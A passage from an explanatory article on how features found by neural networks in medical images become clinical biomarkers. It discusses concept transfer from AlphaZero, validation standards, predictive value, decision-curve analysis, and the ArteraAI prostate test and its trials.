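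An association can reasonably count as a new sign of disease if it holds up in such comparisons, including in places where the likely confounders are distributed differently. A causal claim needs stronger evidence. For example, if someone proposes to treat colon cancer by blocking the tumour's supply of fat, experiments have to show that the supply affects the cancer.

A proposed mechanism adds little if someone thought of it after seeing the result, as in the example of collarbones on chest X-rays. It becomes evidence when it predicts something researchers have not yet measured and the measurement later matches the prediction.

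### Learning from a model instead of deploying it

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah is closely associated with "microscope AI", an idea from AI safety research. People train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves, instead of deploying the network. The pathologists in Monza did something like this when they learned the tumour-adipose feature from examples and then looked for it through an ordinary microscope.

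This has a practical advantage in medicine, because people are unlikely to learn a scanner artefact they cannot see. It can also greatly reduce accuracy. People who had learned the retinal features were much less accurate than the best network, although the tumour-adipose feature predicted survival nearly as well as the network it came from.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of transfer a condition of understanding. It adopts a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A program that found the best possible battery material would not provide understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principle elsewhere. The paper also proposes a test in which a machine teaches a student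 and a referee then questions both. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the machine counts as having understood the subject.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people something new from a network. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. The team compared the line of play it preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for a short list of weights, $v$, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

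$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's embeddings after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior line. Each such $v$ is a candidate concept. The team kept only candidates that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which excluded 97.6%. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts could be expressed at least as well in terms of human games.

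Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Then they studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

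The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Calculated across the 13 concepts, the standard error would be at least 0.3 (present author's calculation), so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. The retinal training study had the same weakness.

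Even if experts perfectly learned what a network had found, this would be weaker evidence of a discovery in medicine than in chess. AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its moves are worth learning, and anyone can play them out to test them. A medical network's high AUC doesn't guarantee that what it has found is worth learning. A radiologist could learn within minutes to tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's by the metal token at the edge, and so predict pneumonia fairly well. The radiologist could explain this rule, use it without a computer and teach it to students, but it has nothing to do with lungs. Krenn and colleagues explicitly set aside whether the machine's explanation is true.

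Successfully teaching people to use a cue does not show that the cue is biological. A real sign also may not be teachable by eye. For example, software can measure the lighter colour around a swollen macula even where people cannot see it.

### New to whom

Krenn and colleagues note that a finding may be new to one scientist, to a field or to all of science. Everything is new to a network trained without any medical knowledge, so novelty to the network matters little. For a medical discovery, the relevant comparison is with what specialists anywhere already know.

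Schut's team measured novelty in chess using archives of games as a record of human knowledge. The nearest equivalent in medicine is the written reports of radiologists and pathologists, but these contain only what the doctors thought worth mentioning. Even in chess the measure is indirect, since grandmasters may know a plan but never play it because they think it is bad.

Researchers therefore have to search the literature for descriptions of the feature, because a search for the name they gave it, such as "tumour-adipose feature", can find only work that came after the name. Searches for fat tissue and survival, or for inflamed fat and lymph nodes, would lead to the earlier studies by Kather's and Brockmoeller's groups. Searching for the same sign in other organs and with other kinds of imaging also helps. For example, someone who finds a redder area around the optic disc should look at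 measurements of the choroid as well as studies of photographs. For the hobnail cells, a search for the cell type and the gene together would probably have been enough.

Specialists know some things that have never been published, so before showing them any results, researchers could ask several of them to list every sign they would expect to predict the outcome. Asking afterwards is less informative, because many signs seem familiar once someone has pointed them out.

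Rediscovery is still useful as evidence that a self-taught network can contain ideas that people recognise. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it never trained on a human game. Krenn and colleagues warn, however, that success at rediscovery does not guarantee success at finding something new. Researchers who know the answer may unintentionally steer the method towards it, for instance in how they represent the data. Pathologists' annotations can help a team to name autoencoder features for known patterns of prostate cancer, but no such annotations exist for unknown signs.

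An independent rediscovery, such as SARIFA, can confirm that the first finding was real. Many findings, like the tumour-adipose feature, are only partly new, so a discovery claim is easier to check if researchers specify which part is new.

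## From a named feature to a clinical biomarker

A feature can be new and real and still be no help to a patient. What researchers have to show depends on the decision that doctors would base on it. The official American glossary is the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests and devices in the United States. The glossary sorts biomarkers by use, and four of its categories matter here:

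- A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease. Lighter colour around the fovea would be one if it reliably indicated a swollen macula.
- A risk biomarker indicates that a healthy person may develop a disease. Mirai's score for future breast cancer is an example.
- A prognostic biomarker indicates how likely relapse, death or another event is in people who already have the disease, as SARIFA does in colon cancer.
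- A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than similar people without it to benefit from a treatment, or to be harmed by it.

In this vocabulary, a marker that forecasts death is prognostic, although all four "predict" something in ordinary speech. No team has shown that any of the features described so far is predictive in the technical sense.

The working group also separates three kinds of evidence. Analytical validation shows that a test measures what it should accurately and repeatably. Clinical validation shows that the result identifies the disease or predicts the outcome acceptably well. Clinical utility means that using the test leads to a net improvement in health or provides useful information for care. Improving health is the stricter of these two criteria, since almost any accurate test provides information that someone could call useful.

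### Would another scanner give the same result?

Numerical features can change with the equipment. Wu and Chen (2026), in *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, note that an MRI feature can depend on the magnet's strength, the timing of the contrast agent and the manufacturer's software, even when two hospitals use a scan of the same name. For a feature that people judge by eye, such as SARIFA, the equivalent test is whether two readers agree.

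FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast describes a typical study. The software estimates the risk that breast cancer will spread, using scanned slides and three facts about the patient. Three laboratories scanned 50 samples on five days, with two models of scanner. The study included borderline samples because a small shift in the score changes a patient's category only near the cut-off. The software rated 25 samples as high-risk with one scanner model and 24 with the other. These totals could be similar even if the software rated different samples as high-risk, so such studies also have to compare the results sample by sample. Scanning the same slide repeatedly also does not show whether a slide that another laboratory had cut and stained would get the same score.

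Analytical validation shows that a feature can be measured reliably, but not that it is related to disease. A program could pass by reading the metal token at the edge of a chest X-ray almost perfectly on any scanner.

### When most positive results are false

Clinical validation has to take place in the kind of patients who would get the test, because the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it is positive in 80% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 80%, so it is negative in 80% of people without it. If 2% of people have the disease, the results for 10,000 people are:

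| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 160 | 1,960 | 2,120 |
| Negative | 40 | 7,840 | 7,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The share of positive results that are true, called the positive predictive value, is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.98} = \frac{160}{2{,}120} \approx 7.5\%$$

In a study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 80%. Discovery studies often have such a mix, because researchers collect as many cases as they can find.

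This test is reasonably strong by the standards of medical imaging research. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, its AUC is about 0.88 (present author's calculation), well above the 0.70 of the network that led researchers to the pale eyelid margin. A feature with an effect size of 0.3, like those in the retina, would perform far worse. At a prevalence of 2%, the specificity would have to be 98.4% for half of the positive results to be true.

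Whether about 12 false alarms for each true case are acceptable depends on what happens next. They may be if a positive result leads to a cheap blood test, but probably not if it leads to surgery. Decision-curve analysis makes this trade-off explicit. If doctors would accept at most $k$ false alarms to find one true case, the net benefit of testing $n$ people is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}$$

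With $k = 19$, the test in the table has a net benefit of 0.0057, which is as good as finding 57 cases in 10,000 people without any false alarms. With $k = 9$, the net benefit is −0.0058, so testing no one would be better.

*Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting this analysis together with calibration. A test is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the event. The AUC can't reveal poor calibration because it depends only on how the test ranks patients, so a network could double every patient's predicted risk and keep the same AUC.

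### Cut-offs and known risk factors

A score needs a cut-off before it can trigger a decision, and choosing the cut-off after looking at the outcomes makes the score seem better than it is. Douglas Altman and colleagues showed in 1994 that searching for the cut-off with the smallest p-value can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 40%. Chang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to fix the cut-offs and the whole analysis, including image preparation, before testing begins.

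A marker also has to add something to what doctors already measure. Wu and Chen describe a study by Bhatia and colleagues of 88 patients whose melanoma had spread to the brain. Several features of their MRI scans were associated with survival, but the leading one was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors. An image feature can be closely related to survival just because it reflects something like tumour size, which a radiologist can measure directly. *Integrating multi-omics with machine learning*, a review from October 2026, calls for evidence of value beyond established clinical variables before a marker enters routine care.

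Readers can check these points only if researchers report them. Researchers who follow REMARK, a 2005 checklist for studies of prognostic tumour markers, report how they chose their cut-offs, which patients they excluded, and the marker's effect in an analysis that includes the standard prognostic factors, whether or not the result is significant. TRIPOD+AI is a similar checklist for prediction models. A badly designed study can satisfy either checklist, but the reporting makes its flaws easier to notice.

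### Why poor survival does not show who benefits

A feature that predicts early death may not predict whether a treatment works in the patients who have it, so it may not be a good reason to treat them more aggressively. Suppose everyone in a study received chemotherapy, and 30% of patients with the feature died within five years, compared with 15% of those without it. The table gives three sets of death rates without chemotherapy that are all compatible with this result (invented numbers).

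| Deaths without chemotherapy, with feature | Deaths without chemotherapy, without feature | Who benefits from chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Both groups |
| 30% | 25% | Only patients without the feature |
| 50% | 15% | Only patients with the feature |

The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it includes no untreated patients. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) explains that researchers generally need to compare a treatment with a control in patients with and without the marker. The melanoma drug vemurafenib is one exception. It targets a particular *BRAF* mutation, and early evidence that it would not work without the mutation was so strong that the decisive trials enrolled only patients who had it.

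A purely prognostic marker can still affect treatment decisions. In the first row of the table, chemotherapy prevents a quarter of the deaths in both groups, which is 10 deaths per 100 patients with the feature but only 5 per 100 without it. Some patients might accept the side effects for the larger benefit but not for the smaller one. This reasoning requires separate evidence that the treatment works in both groups. So far, the tumour-adipose feature has only retrospective evidence. Researchers could look for it on stored slides from a trial that randomly assigned colon cancer patients to chemotherapy or no chemotherapy.

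### ArteraAI: a prostate cancer test without a named feature

Many men who receive radiotherapy for prostate cancer also take drugs that suppress testosterone. This hormone therapy lowers the risk that the cancer will spread, but it can cause hot flashes, weaker bones and loss of sexual function, and most men with localized disease would not develop metastases even without it. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on biopsy slides and clinical data to identify the men who benefit. The company Artera sells a test developed from this work.

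The training data had a serious confounder. All the men who received short-term hormone therapy came from one trial and all the men who received radiotherapy alone came from another, so any difference between the trials could look like an effect of the drugs. Spratt and colleagues then fixed the model and its cut-off and tested both on 1,594 men from a third trial, RTOG 9408, which had assigned hormone therapy at random. A difference between the two training trials could not easily produce a difference in benefit in RTOG 9408. The table shows the share of men whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body within 15 years.

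| Test result | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 |
| Negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |

The effect of hormone therapy differed significantly between men with positive and negative results (p = 0.01), which is the evidence that the marker is predictive. The columns also show that looking at a single treatment group can be misleading. Among men who had radiotherapy alone, a positive result looked like a sign of poor prognosis. Among men who also had hormone therapy, outcomes did not differ significantly between those with positive and negative results, so a study of those men alone might have dismissed the marker as useless.

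Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men with intermediate-risk cancer did not benefit from hormone therapy. That is somewhat too strong, because the confidence interval for men with a negative result includes a risk reduction of up to 3.7 percentage points. The test also did not identify men whose overall survival improved more with hormone therapy (p = 0.23), but such a difference would be hard to detect because 78% of the deaths had causes other than prostate cancer. The paper calls the two statisticians who ran the validation independent, but lists both as Artera employees.

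The FDA (2025) authorized the software ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025 only as a prognostic test, which uses slides alone to estimate the ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. According to HIT Consultant, the version that also predicts benefit from hormone therapy is sold in the United States through a separate route, as a laboratory-developed test.

Artera trained the authorized software mainly on slides from randomized trials, but the pivotal study tested it on 886 patients from three American sites. The FDA reports that 28.1% of men in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category developed metastases within ten years, compared with 8.1% overall. Among African American men in the low-risk category, the figure was 9.0%, higher than the overall average. This estimate is very uncertain because only 72 of the patients were African American, but the low-risk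 category may not indicate the same level of risk for African American men.

The FDA's assessment of benefit compares each category with the average patient rather than with the risk groups that doctors already use. Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022) compared an earlier model with those risk groups in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*. For metastasis within five years, the model's AUC was 0.83 on patients with pre-treatment slides, compared with 0.72 for the standard risk groups. Some of this gain may have come from using clinical data in finer detail, since the standard groups reduce several measurements to a few categories. Esteva and colleagues tested versions with fewer clinical variables, but not a version without slides, which would have shown how much the slides added.

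Artera has since extended the approach to other cancers. The FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026, with the prostate software as the precedent.

### Changing decisions is not yet improving outcomes

An Australian trial called ASTuTE is testing what happens when doctors use the prostate test that predicts benefit from hormone therapy. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first 200 patients. Each man and his doctor decided about hormone therapy before the test and again afterwards. The decision changed in 27.5% of cases. Of the 74 men who had planned to take the drugs, 52 decided against them, while only three of the other 126 decided to take them.

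This shows that the test influences care, but not that it improves care. No comparison group had the second consultation without a test result, and the trial is a partnership with Artera. Of the 30 men whom the test predicted would benefit from hormone therapy, 17 went without it. Most of them had a low absolute risk of metastasis, which the test report also includes and which is a reasonable ground for refusing.

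The low risks make it hard to show an effect on outcomes. The median ten-year risk of metastasis was 2.6% in the higher-risk group. If hormone therapy lowered that risk by 36%, as it did on average in RTOG 9408, about 110 men would have to take it to prevent one metastasis (present author's calculation). Fewer side effects are therefore the more realistic benefit to look for. The trial will eventually cover 800 men and measure their quality of life, but it has no control group, so it cannot show how they would have fared without the test.

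The test was also positive in only 15% of the Australian patients, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408. The patients may have been different, or the scores may be different on newer slides. Comparing treated and untreated men diagnosed recently would show whether the old cut-off still identifies those who benefit.

### What an explanation would add

None of this required anyone to name a feature. A pathologist did describe 25 groups of similar patches for Esteva's team, but the network that produced the groups was trained without outcome data, so the descriptions show which kinds of tissue it distinguishes, not which kinds raise a patient's risk. The FDA's requirements for this type of software include evidence of reproducibility, clinical data independent of the development data, and results for relevant patient subgroups, but not an explanation of the score.

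Explanation and validation can each exist without the other. Artera's network has better evidence from randomized patients than any named feature in the seven cases, but pathologists have not learned a new sign of aggressive cancer from it. SARIFA is a sign they can describe and look for, but nobody has shown that patients live longer when doctors act on it.

A named feature has practical advantages. Pathologists can look for SARIFA with an ordinary microscope, whereas Artera has to validate its software for each new type of scanner. If a named feature stops predicting survival at a hospital, people can examine the slides to try to find out why. Chang and colleagues propose a minimum set of tests for explanations, but passing them would not show that a score predicts survival in new patients.

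Researchers can also explain an imaging feature by checking it against biology. If they believe that a texture on a CT scan reflects immune cells, they can stain tissue from the same tumours with antibodies that mark those cells, then count the cells. Wu and Chen describe a study by Khorrami and colleagues of 139 lung cancer patients, in which a feature of the tissue around the tumour correlated with the density of immune cells in a subset of cases. Sun and colleagues used the activity of genes related to CD8 T cells, which can kill tumour cells, to develop a CT signature, then tested it in separate groups of patients.

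Such a match makes it less likely that the feature is an artefact of the scanner, but much of the biology remains uncertain. Swelling, scar tissue and immune cells can look alike on a scan. Even an accurate count of CD8 T cells does not show whether they can still attack the tumour or are exhausted. Wu and Chen add that these associations do not establish that a marker predicts benefit from a particular treatment.

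### How many markers reach prospective testing

In a prospective study, researchers fix the test and the analysis before they follow new patients. Few AI-derived imaging markers seem to reach this stage, but there is no reliable count. The nearest figure is in *Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis*, a September 2026 review, which cites an earlier source as finding that fewer than 5% of FDA-cleared AI devices for radiology have undergone prospective testing. Many of these devices detect things that radiologists already look for. The share among newly proposed markers could well be lower, since most never become a product.

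Other reviews from 2026 reach similar conclusions but don't give a percentage. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* contrasts the rapid growth in computer-generated candidates with the "limited number" that have reached authorization and routine use. Wu and Chen regard AI-derived imaging markers for immunotherapy as investigational, mainly because the studies are small and retrospective and seldom include outside patients.

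Prostate pathology is further along. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* lists it among the areas with evidence beyond retrospective comparisons, although much of that evidence concerns detecting and grading cancer rather than new markers. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, however, describes tests that predict outcomes or benefit from treatment as promising but not fully ready for deployment, because researchers often apply them to trials that ended years ago. RTOG 9408, for instance, enrolled patients between 1994 and 2001. Random assignment still makes the comparison between treatments fair, but it does not guarantee that the result holds for patients who receive modern radiotherapy.

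EAGLE, a network that predicts *EGFR* mutations from slides of lung cancer, is one marker that has reached a prospective study. Chang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 on new cases. In earlier tests, EAGLE could have reduced rapid genetic testing by about 43% without missing more mutations. The prospective study only simulated its use in care, so it could not measure effects on patients' health.
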